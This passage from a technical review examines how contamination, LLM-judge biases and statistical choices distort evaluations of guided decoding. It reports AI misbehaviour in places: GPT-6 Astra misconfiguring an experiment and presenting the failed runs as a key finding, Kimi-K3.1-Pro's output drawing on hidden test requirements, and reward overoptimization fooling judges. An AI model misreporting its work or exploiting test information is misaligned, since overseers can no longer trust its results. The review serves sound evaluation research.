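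Even hidden tests can leak. On 9 of 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at a computer's command line, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included requirements found only in the hidden tests, according to an automatic judge. Its predecessor's output did so on one task. In such cases the model has information about how the gold signal works as well as about the questions.

None of these contamination studies tested guidance at decoding time, so they don't measure how much contamination hides or exaggerates a guidance failure. One could measure this directly by training base models on known numbers of copies of the test set, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, and then plotting accuracy against guidance strength for each model.

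### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to test on items written after the training data ended. For a guided system, the items must be newer than the latest training cutoff among the base model, the guide and any reward model. The reward model may be newer than the model it guides. Recent tests are often small. For example, AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Recent tests may also be harder or easier than the old ones.

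A matched copy such as GSM1k is larger and controls for difficulty, but Scale AI paid its annotators about $180,000 to produce it. Publishing such a test allows later models to train on it, while keeping it private makes results harder for others to verify. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls for releasing tests in a form that can be used to evaluate models but not to train them.

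Changing the numbers in old problems takes much less work. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) did this with GSM8K and counted logical errors. The gap between changed and original questions was 6 percent for Gemma 2 2B, which suggests contamination, but −2 percent for Phi-3-Mini, which doesn't. For coding tasks, Qin and colleagues compared 89 familiar problems with versions that had different requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent, though some of that drop could be because the changed tasks are harder.

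Altering test items does not always remove the advantage of having seen the originals. It did in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, where contaminated models scored about zero once the wording or the numbers changed. But models that small also scored about zero without contamination, so a partial benefit would have been hard to see.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) found that contamination still helped larger models after the tasks were reworded or restructured. He wrote 2,048 coding tasks with four options each, where the right option depended on an arbitrary fact that the task did not reveal. He tuned two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared the copies task by task. Knowing the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks, 3.2 to 10.3 points on the reworded tasks and 2.8 to 5.6 points on the restructured tasks.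 Rewording a task can stop a model from relying on memorized text, but not from using a remembered fact that still decides the answer.

Randomly generated problems, like Wu and colleagues' arithmetic, avoid both kinds of memory and never run out, but they cover only what a generator can produce. A reward model trained on ordinary questions may also judge these unfamiliar problems badly, which would exaggerate how often guidance fails in normal use.

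A guidance study is most informative when it reports guided and unguided scores separately for old and new items. If guidance lowers the score by 6 points on GSM8K and 10 on GSM1k, memorization may be masking part of the harm. A loss on the old items alone would suggest that guidance is disrupting recall. Small differences in difficulty matter less here, because each set has its own unguided baseline, but noise matters more. With 1,200 items in each set and one answer per item, the difference between the two losses has a standard error of about 2.7 points if all the results are independent, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance. Drawing many answers to each question, as Huang and colleagues did, would reduce the error from sampling answers, but only more questions would reduce the rest.

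## Win rates from language-model judges

Most requests to a chatbot, such as one for advice on a job interview, have no single right answer to check. Many studies of guided decoding therefore use a judge. A judged comparison usually runs as follows:

1. The guided system and a second system answer the same prompt. The second system may be the unguided base model, a tuned model or a fixed reference model.
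2. A program puts the prompt, the two answers and a list of criteria into one request to the judge. It varies which answer comes first, because judges tend to favor one position.
3. The judge names the better answer or gives each a score.
4. The program averages the results over all prompts into a win rate, with ties counting half.

The judge's instructions vary between studies. In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) had GPT-4 score each of two answers from 1 to 10, considering helpfulness, harmlessness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. GPT-4 wrote both scores before its explanation, so the explanation could not influence them.

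### Weak-to-strong search on AlpacaEval 2.0

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), its developers chose them to represent what users asked on a public demo and validated the automatic judging against 20,000 human annotations. In version 2.0, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The main figure reported is usually the length-controlled win rate, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

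Zhou and colleagues used this benchmark to test chunk-level beam search on five models that could already follow instructions. Their guides were two pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, each with a tuned and an untuned version. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo in percent, with the Zephyr result before the slash and the Tulu result after.

| Base model | Unguided | Adding logits | Best-of-n | Chunk-level search |
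|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 10.1 | 9.1 / 10.1 | 13.1 / 11.6 | 13.7 / 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 16.2 | 15.5 / 16.6 | 17.6 / 16.7 | 19.1 / 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | – | 25.4 / 22.4 | 27.2 / 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | – | 36.6 / 36.0 | 37.9 / 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | – | 19.6 / 18.6 | 20.1 / 19.8 |

Chunk-level search raised the win rate in all ten cases, by 2.9 to 4.7 points. A single gain of this size could be due to chance. If each comparison is a simple win or loss and the results are independent, the 3.5-point gain for Llama-3-70B has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The consistent gains across all ten cases are more convincing, although the cases share the same prompts and judge.

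Zhou and colleagues describe the improvements from best-of-n and from adding logits as limited, if any, which is fair for adding logits but not for best-of-n with the Zephyr guide. Adding logits changed the win rate by between −1.0 and +0.4 points, even at the best of four weights. Because this method needs a shared vocabulary, they could test it only on the Llama 2 models. With the Zephyr guide, best-of-n achieved between 48 and 88 percent of the gain from chunk-level search. With the Tulu guide it did less well, and for Llama-3-8B it fell slightly below the unguided score.

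The guides did poorly on this benchmark. The tuned Zephyr model won 13.2 percent of comparisons and the tuned Tulu model won 9.5 percent. Tuning hardly changed the small Tulu model's length-controlled win rate, which was 9.0 percent without it. Yet the difference between the tuned and untuned Tulu models' log-probabilities improved much stronger models, so a guide's own win rate is a poor indication of how useful it will be.

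GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the reference model. If it favors its own style, it will underrate guided and unguided answers alike, so comparing the two cancels much of the bias. The bias does not cancel if guidance makes answers more like GPT-4's. This could plausibly happen with the Tulu guide, which was trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of preferences based on GPT-4's ratings.

Zhou and colleagues also scored the answers with two reward models and report that chunk-level search came first by every measure. Their results for Llama-2-70B with the Tulu guide are an exception. Both reward models scored adding logits highest, but it had the lowest length-controlled win rate of the three methods, so the best method in this case depends on the gold signal.

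These results don't show where stronger guidance would start to do harm, because Zhou and colleagues report only one search setting per base model. The settings were also mild. For the 70-billion-parameter models, they kept two partial responses, drew two continuations of each and used chunks of 30 tokens. The matching best-of-4 runs diverge from the base model by at most 0.64 nats, far less than the divergence of about 5 nats at which performance with Cobbe and colleagues' math verifier peaked.

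### Judged results for other decoders

Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS, their token-level method, with other decoding methods on 300 prompts from a dialogue data set, using a base model and a guide with 7 billion parameters each. They report that ARGS won or tied 64.3 percent of comparisons with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and 54.3 percent of comparisons with ordinary top-k sampling.

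These figures count each tie as a win, so they are higher than plain win rates. If 8 percent of comparisons are ties, two equally good systems each "win or tie" 54 percent of the time. The advantage over top-k sampling may therefore be close to zero, and the standard error is about 3 points. The advantage over greedy decoding is too large for ties to explain.

Khanov and colleagues varied w, the weight on the reward model's score, but they measured the results by the guide's own reward, variety of wording and coherence. The reward rose and then fell as w increased, and coherence declined at high w. The fall in reward is over-steering rather than overoptimization, in which quality peaks before the proxy reward does. They used the judge only at w = 1.5, which they had chosen because it gave the highest reward on validation data. If overoptimization occurred, this setting was already too strong.

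Later experiments with ARGS support that concern. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) found that w = 1.5 produced gibberish on AlpacaEval 2.0, where answers are longer than the 128 tokens Khanov and colleagues allowed, and they had to lower w to 0.4. The decline that *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* found in ARGS at high guidance strength is the clearest example of overoptimization in token-level guidance among these studies' judge results.

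Mudgal and colleagues plotted judged win rates against KL divergence. Their guide, a prefix scorer, predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. The guide and the base model were both versions of PaLM 2-XXS, and the much larger PaLM 2-L compared guided answers with unguided ones. Guiding individual tokens barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing among blocks of text helped substantially, but best-of-n did better still. One reason may be that the prefix scorers matched human preferences on 63 percent of test pairs, compared with 71 percent for the reward model used in best-of-n.

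Mudgal and colleagues kept to divergences below 10 nats because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that. Their plots can therefore show a peak below 10 nats, but not what happens at higher divergences. For the block method, the divergences are upper bounds, so the true range may be much narrower.

GenARM trains a language model, the guide, on preference data so that its log-probability for each token serves as a reward. At each step, GenARM multiplies the base model's probability for a token by the guide's probability raised to a power that sets the guidance strength. Xu and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0 using a 7-billion-parameter guide with Tulu 2 base models of up to 70 billion parameters. When win rates were measured against the smallest Tulu 2 model, guidance closed more than 70 percent of the gap between the unguided and the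 directly tuned 70-billion-parameter models.

When Xu and colleagues replaced the reference with GPT-4, that share dropped to just over 60 percent for length-controlled win rates and 50 percent for raw ones. The ranking of methods also changed, even though their answers were the same. GenARM had beaten best-of-16 when the reference was the small Tulu model, but best-of-16 had the higher length-controlled win rate against GPT-4. Xu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the length correction and prefer direct comparisons between the two methods, which GenARM won. Whatever the cause, a ranking based on one reference model may not hold for another.

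The main comparison used one guidance strength, so it could not show whether the win rate peaks as guidance gets stronger. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues combined a guide for helpfulness with one for harmlessness and varied their weights. This measured the trade-off between the two goals, not the effect of strengthening a single guide. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) build on GenARM and also combine objectives according to a user's preferences. A curve over their mix of objectives would not show the effect of stronger overall guidance either.

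*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested much stronger guidance. As the number of candidates per 16-token block rose from 2 to 16, the upper bound on divergence grew from 2.9 to 27.7 nats, and the reward on the worst-served objective rose from 0.68 to 1.27. But this comparison measured reward, not a judge's preference, so quality could have declined even as the reward steadily rose.

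The largest judged gain came from proxy-tuning. Liu and colleagues used it to raise a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's win rate on AlpacaFarm from 3.7 to 88.0 percent, 2.4 points below the directly tuned chat model. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compares every model with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. As with the math problems, some of this gain may come simply from getting an untuned model to answer the question. The result also covers only one weight, so it doesn't show whether a different weight would have been better.

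### A judged curve that rises and falls

The most detailed curves of judged win rates come from tuning rather than decoding. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) that tune a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings of the penalty on divergence. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 Reddit posts with human-written ones.

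As divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest held up better, especially with IPO. With a weak penalty, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so the evidence is the repeated pattern rather than any single drop.

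Rafailov and colleagues then fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to win rates instead of gold rewards. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in the square root of KL, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The data therefore confirm that the win rate rises and then falls, but they don't show which formula is right. Neither can hold at very large KL divergences, because a win rate can't go below zero.

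These experiments show that a judge can detect overoptimization if a study covers a wide enough range. They also bear on guidance because many small guides are products of the same kind of tuning. Zhou and colleagues tuned their GPT-2 guides with DPO, and the score those guides supply is the log-probability difference that DPO trains. Three findings probably carry over:

- Small models overoptimize sooner, so a small guide may have passed its own peak before anyone uses it.
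- For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to its win rate. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose a guide.
- Preference data leave the score of unseen responses largely undetermined. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is equally low if the model splits its answers between A and B or if it always gives a third answer, C, that the data never mention. A guide tuned this way could give C a very high score for no good reason.

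Raising the weight α in emulated fine-tuning also resembles weakening the divergence penalty in tuning, because doubling α is roughly the same as halving the penalty for the same implicit reward. The curve might then have a similar shape, but it may peak at a different divergence.

### What a win rate against a fixed reference can miss

A win rate ignores how much better or worse each answer is, so comparing against fixed reference answers can hide severe damage. Suppose the reference answers to 100 prompts all deserve 7 points out of 10.

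| | Answers worth 8 | Answers worth 6 | Answers worth 0 | Win rate | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 6.8 |
| Guided | 45 | 45 | 10 | 45% | 6.3 |

If guidance turns five losing answers in a hundred into wins and ruins ten others that were already losing to the reference, the win rate rises by five points. A lot of this damage can go undetected when the reference is strong. Unguided gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had a length-controlled win rate of only 16 percent against GPT-4 Turbo, so most of its answers could have become worse without affecting the result.

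Comparing guided answers directly with unguided ones would reveal the problem in this example. If the other 85 answers are unchanged and count as ties, the guided system's win rate is 47.5 percent, below the 50 percent that means no difference. But this win rate still doesn't show that the ten losses were much larger than the five gains.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 805 answers has a 45 percent chance of containing none. A single dangerous answer would change the win rate by at most 0.12 percentage points. Finding such failures requires a targeted test, or at least a separate count of the worst answers.

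Judges also miss factual errors. A judge's instructions may mention accuracy, as Khanov and colleagues' did, but the judge normally sees only the prompt and the two answers. If it hasn't learned the correct fact, it may choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious correct one. A guide could therefore mislead a judge much as Wen and colleagues' tuned models misled people. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their search helps on tasks with known answers or only adapts a model's existing knowledge and skills to what people prefer.

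## Judge biases and how to correct for them

A judge's bias distorts a guidance test only if it affects guided and unguided answers differently. If a judge overrates lists but guided and unguided answers contain equally many, the error cancels. Guidance tends to make the answers differ in ways that matter to the judge, because a guide trained on preferences pushes outputs towards the features preferred in its training data, and judges often overrate the same features.

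The same judge bias can distort win rates more as guidance gets stronger. Suppose a fifth of unguided answers contain a list, and the judge prefers an answer with a list 10 percentage points more often than its quality warrants. The bias then adds 2 points to the unguided model's win rate against a fixed reference. If the guide picks an answer with a list whenever there is one, 59 percent of best-of-4 answers and 97 percent of best-of-16 answers contain a list, and the bias adds 5.9 and 9.7 points. With best-of-16, the bias could therefore hide a real loss of almost 8 points relative to the unguided model.

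### Position

Many judges favor an answer based on its position, either first or second. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had models choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals. Reversing the order changed a model's probability of preferring one proposal by up to 25 percentage points.

Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of content in 40 percent of comparisons and is right in all the others. A guided system that truly wins 45 percent of comparisons appears to win 67 percent if its answer always comes first. If the order of the answers is random, it appears to win 47 percent. Randomizing the order stops the bias from favoring either system, but the bias still pulls every win rate towards 50 percent. If the true win rate falls from 60 to 45 percent as guidance gets stronger, the measured rate falls only from 56 to 47, so a slight decline past the peak is easier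 to miss.

Showing each pair in both orders has the same average effect and also shows which pairs the judge decides by position. Most studies would count those as ties. Swapping the order removes the position bias, but it does not make the judge better at assessing quality. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, and the models most sensitive to order still tended to agree least with the experts.

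### Length

GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, which can inflate the AlpacaEval win rates of wordy models, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. A guide that lengthens answers may therefore raise the win rate without improving them, and one that shortens answers may appear to make them worse.

The length-controlled win rate is meant to remove this effect. As *RainbowPO* explains, AlpacaEval fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the answer and the reference. In simplified form:

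log-odds of a win = model term + instruction term + b × length difference

The fitted constant b measures how strongly the judge's preference varies with length. To get the length-controlled rate, AlpacaEval sets the length difference to zero, converts the log-odds back into probabilities and averages them over all instructions.

Suppose the first two terms add up to −0.2, b is 0.6 per 100 words, and a guided answer is 100 words longer than the reference. The log-odds are then 0.4, which is a 60 percent chance of winning. Without the length term, they are −0.2, or 45 percent. If the guided answer were instead 100 words shorter, its chance of winning would be 31 percent, and the correction would raise it to 45 percent.

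Length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that length control helps when comparing many different chatbots, but weaker evidence that it helps when comparing one base model at several guidance strengths, where the differences are smaller and the change in length has a single cause.

The regression also adjusts for length whether the extra words are padding or content. If the unguided model leaves out a necessary step and guidance adds it, the extra words are the improvement. People might then prefer the longer answers 60 percent of the time, just as the judge does, while the length-controlled rate of 45 percent suggests a loss. The opposite error happens when a guide cuts useful detail. Eisenstein and colleagues' optimized news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, and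 length control would credit such summaries with some wins they didn't deserve.

To estimate the effect of length, AlpacaEval's regression needs both long and short answers from each model, a condition statisticians call positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* notes that AlpacaEval doesn't check this condition. If a strong guide makes every answer long, the length-controlled win rate is an estimate for short answers that the system never wrote. The paper suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers to supply the missing lengths. In a guidance study, such prompts would also show whether the guided system still wins when its answers are as long as the unguided system's.

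### Style over substance

Controlling for length corrects a judge's bias toward other superficial features only where those features correlate with length. The judge may still overrate answers that use headings, sound confident or repeat the wording of the request.

Baig and colleagues found a bias of this last kind. Their experts' rubric asked raters not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but models given the same rubric still gave this too much weight. The models' explanations suggest that the question drove 42 percent of their predictions for pairs written for the same question, compared with 5 percent for pairs written for different questions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result shows that telling a judge to ignore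 something may not be enough.

In a guidance test, style bias usually exaggerates the benefit, because the guide and the judge were often trained on similar preferences. A judge biased toward lists would have scored the large increase in lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment as an improvement. Counting lists, headings and hedges at each guidance strength needs no judge and shows which of these features the guide amplifies. One could also add these counts to the length regression, at the same risk of removing real improvements, since a list may be the best way to present a recipe.

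### The judge's own text and its relatives

Judges may also favor their own text. In one test, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) had models score summaries from 1 to 5 and compared each model's score for its own summary with its score for another model's summary of the same article. If GPT-4 gave its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0, Claude 2's share of the total would be 2/(2 + 3), or 0.4. But a share below one half does not prove bias, because GPT-4's summary may have been better.

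Later studies try to separate bias from quality, and their results vary with the method and the material:

- *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank that a judge gives its own medical answer with the rank that outside judges give the same answer. Each of the eight judges favored its own. Telling judges which model wrote each answer changed the effect by only about 8 percent, so hiding the names is little protection.
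- Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer from such a pair, and subtracted a baseline from pairs that did not include the judge's answers. Models could favor or disfavor their own text, and more capable models were not reliably fairer.
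- *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses models of similar ability as a baseline. On MATH500 this removed almost 99 percent of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, seven of 11 judges still showed a significant preference for their own answers.
- Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favored stories from their own model family only slightly.

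None of these baselines is neutral. Yang and colleagues' two scoring models agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66, and any bias they share affects which answers count as equal. The medical study relies on outside judges in the same way. The MATH500 result suggests that much apparent self-preference comes from uncertainty about hard questions. A model that made a mistake when solving a problem is likely to miss the same mistake when grading the solution.

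In most guidance studies the judge did not write the answers, but it may have influenced the guide's training. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a judge favors "student" models trained on data it generated. The bias was larger for smaller students and harder to detect on subjective questions. Both findings are worrying here, because guides are small and judges mostly grade open-ended answers. Unlike a student, though, a guide only steers another model's answers. In best-of-n, the guide can at most pick the base model's answers that most resemble the judge's. Token-level guidance can introduce phrasing that the base model rarely uses, so leakage is probably a greater risk there.

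Leakage through the guide makes guidance look better than it is, but judge bias can also make it look worse. If the judge is related to the base model and guidance moves the answers away from that family's style, the judge may score them lower even when they are no worse. Some judges do seem to favor related models. In a test of judges that handle images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. The practical check is to repeat the comparison with a judge from another developer that had no part in labeling the guide's training data. If the gain shrinks, some of it probably came from leakage.

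### Answers the judge cannot assess

Judges can be about as reliable as people on ordinary chatbot questions, but the results are very different on harder material. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study, MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 agreed with people 80 to 85 percent of the time and people agreed with one another 81 to 82 percent.

TASTE contains 92 pairs of research proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where an experienced researcher was confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the expert's choice 60 percent of the time, and Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would do so 77 percent of the time. The expert considered these pairs clear-cut, so close calls don't explain the models' failure. With 92 pairs, 60 percent is only about two standard errors above chance, and Fable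 5 reached it only at maximum reasoning effort. At low effort it scored 48 percent.

Human labels on such material also need care. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time, so a study that collected one quick expert opinion per pair would have had a gold signal barely better than chance.

Judges also miss errors that a finished text does not reveal. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A judge that saw only the write-up would probably find the result plausible.

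Random judging errors make the measured difference between two systems smaller than the real one. A judge that is right 60 percent of the time, for wins and losses alike, turns true win rates of 45 and 55 percent into 49 and 51. Detecting a difference of 2 points instead of 10 takes about 25 times as many comparisons. If the judge also tends to accept confident answers as correct, its errors will favor whichever system sounds more confident.

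### Correcting a win rate for the judge's errors

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra can correct the win rate. Sensitivity is the share of true wins that the judge labels as wins, and specificity is the share of true losses that it labels as losses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these rates from answers that people and the judge have both labeled.

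The judge reports a win when it recognizes a true win or mistakes a loss for a win:

apparent win rate = true win rate × sensitivity + (1 − true win rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a guided model truly wins 45 percent of comparisons with the unguided one, and the judge has a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 65 percent. The apparent win rate is 0.45 × 0.85 + 0.55 × 0.35, or 57.5 percent, which looks like a clear improvement even though guidance made the answers worse. With these error rates, a guide that had no effect on quality would appear to win 60 percent of the time, so any apparent win rate below 60 percent means that guidance reduced quality.

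Solving the equation for the true win rate gives

true win rate = (apparent win rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the corrected rate is (0.575 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.65 − 1) = 0.225 / 0.5, or 45 percent. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

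The reversal in this example depends on the two error rates being unequal. If sensitivity and specificity were both 75 percent, J would still be 0.5, but the true 45 percent would appear as 47.5, on the correct side of 50. Position bias produces equal errors when the order is random, while biases towards length, style or related models produce unequal errors because they favor the system with more of the overrated feature. The formula covers only wins and losses, so a study that counts ties as half a win also needs to know how often the judge reports ties by mistake.

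### Why the error rates must come from guided outputs

A judge's sensitivity and specificity can change with guidance strength, so values measured only on unguided answers may be wrong for guided ones. In an invented example, the judge correctly labels 80 percent of wins and 80 percent of losses when guidance is weak. As guidance gets stronger, answers contain more of what the judge overrates, and it labels more of the losses as wins.

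| Guidance | True win rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Apparent win rate | Corrected with the weak-guidance rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 55% | 80% | 80% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| Medium | 45% | 85% | 65% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Strong | 35% | 90% | 45% | 67.3% | 78.8% |

The true win rate falls by 20 points while the apparent rate rises by 14. Correcting with the old error rates makes the false rise steeper, because dividing by J magnifies any remaining error. The corrected rate shows the decline only when the error rates are measured separately for each row.

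Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro. On the biology questions, Gemma was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table shows two judges' estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
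|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction with shared error rates gave a result with the wrong sign, and its 95 percent interval for Mistral Large, −49.3 to −19.4, excluded zero. Separate error rates widened the interval to about −64 to +53, which is too wide to be useful. The judge from the Gemma family also underrated Gemma, so family preference can't explain the result.

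A guidance study has to check whether the judge makes similar errors on its two systems. Their shared base model might make those errors more alike than they were for Gemma and Qwen, but guidance changes the features that mislead judges. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, the difference between the two values, and the uncertainty of that difference. A small difference does not rule out a misleading result. On math questions, Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate and the judges' J values did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a false lead of 5.7 to 8.9 points.

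### Using a small human-labeled sample

Prediction-powered inference, the last row of the biology table, uses human labels in another way. It starts from the win rate that people report on a small sample and uses the judge's verdicts on a larger sample to adjust for luck in the draw:

estimate = human win rate in sample + λ × (judge's win rate elsewhere − judge's win rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge agrees with people. Suppose people label 200 comparisons and prefer the guided answer in 47 percent of them. The judge prefers it in 61.5 percent of the same comparisons and in 57.5 percent of 805 others, so the guided answers in the labeled sample seem to have been slightly better than the rest. With λ = 0.5, the estimated win rate is 47 + 0.5 × (57.5 − 61.5), or 45 percent. The judge's bias towards guided answers affects both of its win rates and cancels when one is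 subtracted from the other.

The gain in precision is small. With the error rates from the 45 percent example, the 200 human labels alone give a standard error of about 3.5 points. Adding the judge's 805 verdicts reduces it to 3.2, as about 50 more human labels would. The Rogan–Gladen formula, with error rates estimated from the same 200 comparisons, has a standard error of about 7 points, so it would be better to use the human labels alone. The formula uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards their direct evidence about the win rate, which makes sense only if the error rates can be reused across systems.

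A poor judge does little harm in prediction-powered inference, because the best λ shrinks towards zero as J does and the estimate falls back on the human labels. On biology, however, the method got the direction right but overestimated Gemma's lead by 9 to 10 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the whole interval was above the true difference. On math, the estimates were within about a point of the truth.

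### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | A tilt towards the first or second answer | Guesses that pull win rates towards 50% |
| Length control | Wins due to padding | Other features of style, and it may remove real gains |
| Judging one quality at a time | Part of the preference for the judge's own text | Most of that preference |
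| Several unrelated judges | Errors that differ between judges | Tastes that all the judges share |
| Reference answers | Errors about facts the reference contains | Questions with many good answers |
| Human-labeled sample | Any difference between the judge and the labelers | The labelers' own errors, and sampling noise |

Swapping the order requires only one extra verdict per pair, so there is little reason to omit it. The evidence on changing the judge's instructions is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers on one quality at a time, which reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* concludes that rubric design is not an effective control, partly because seven of eight judges still favored their own answers without a rubric. The two results are compatible, since removing a rubric differs from splitting one judgment into several,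 and most of the bias remained in both studies.

Unrelated judges are most useful against preference leakage, because a judge that had no part in training the guide is not especially likely to favor it. They help less against biases that many models share, such as favoring long or confident answers. Because of such shared errors, six judges can provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

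Reference answers give a judge facts it may not know, which should help most with questions it can't solve. But the judges of images and text favored their own output both with and without references, although references usually changed how strongly. In open-ended writing, a reference can also introduce a new bias if the judge marks down a good guided answer for taking a different approach from the reference.

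Human labels are the only remedy here that can correct a bias nobody has thought of, but they are the most expensive. The judge's errors change with guidance, so each guidance strength needs its own labels. A curve with eight points and 200 labels per point takes 1,600 labels. Using the same prompts at every strength makes the differences between points more precise without requiring more labels. The labelers need enough time and knowledge to find mistakes. Wen and colleagues' hurried raters approved more wrong answers after optimization than before, and calibrating a judge to such raters would reproduce their errors.

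## How tuning, averaging and short test ranges hide a failure

Even with a perfect gold signal, a study can miss a decline if it tests too few guidance strengths, reports only the best one, or averages over prompts that respond differently. The same choices can also produce a decline that isn't real.

### Stopping before the peak

The earlier best-of-n curve peaks at 4 nats. A test that stops at n = 16, or 1.84 nats, reaches about 90 percent of the peak gain and shows no decline, so the guide looks safe.

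Seeing a clear fall requires going well past the peak. On this curve, the share of the peak gain that stronger guidance loses is

(d / d at the peak − 1)²

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Losing a quarter of the gain takes 2.25 times the peak's divergence, which here means about 22,000 samples. If the peak gain is 10 points of accuracy, that loss is only 2.5 points, so the study also needs enough prompts to detect it.

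Testing a long range takes a lot of computation for best-of-n but not for adding logits, where a large weight takes no more computation than a small one. Zhou and colleagues tried weights only up to α = 4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. With the Zephyr guide, α = 4 was the best weight for both Llama 2 models, so they hadn't found a peak, as on film reviews.

A test range can also start too high. In the earlier example, where the gold reward peaks at n = 5, a study that tested only n = 1 and n = 64 would find that guidance does harm and miss the settings where it helps.

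### Choosing the best setting on the test data

Suppose a study tries five guidance weights that have no effect, and each measured change in accuracy has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The largest of the five changes will be about +1.7 points on average. If every weight really lowered accuracy by 1 point, the best one would still appear to raise it by about 0.7 points on average. This 1.7-point inflation is smaller when the errors are positively correlated, as they usually are if all the weights share the same prompts and unguided baseline. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls to about 1.2 points.

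Choosing the highest point on a curve can also make scores appear to fall when they don't. If a study measures eight guidance strengths with equal true scores and the same independent errors, the highest measured score will exceed the last one by 2.1 points on average. Readers could easily mistake this difference for overoptimization. A study can avoid the problem by comparing two strengths chosen in advance, or by finding the peak on one set of prompts and measuring the fall on another.

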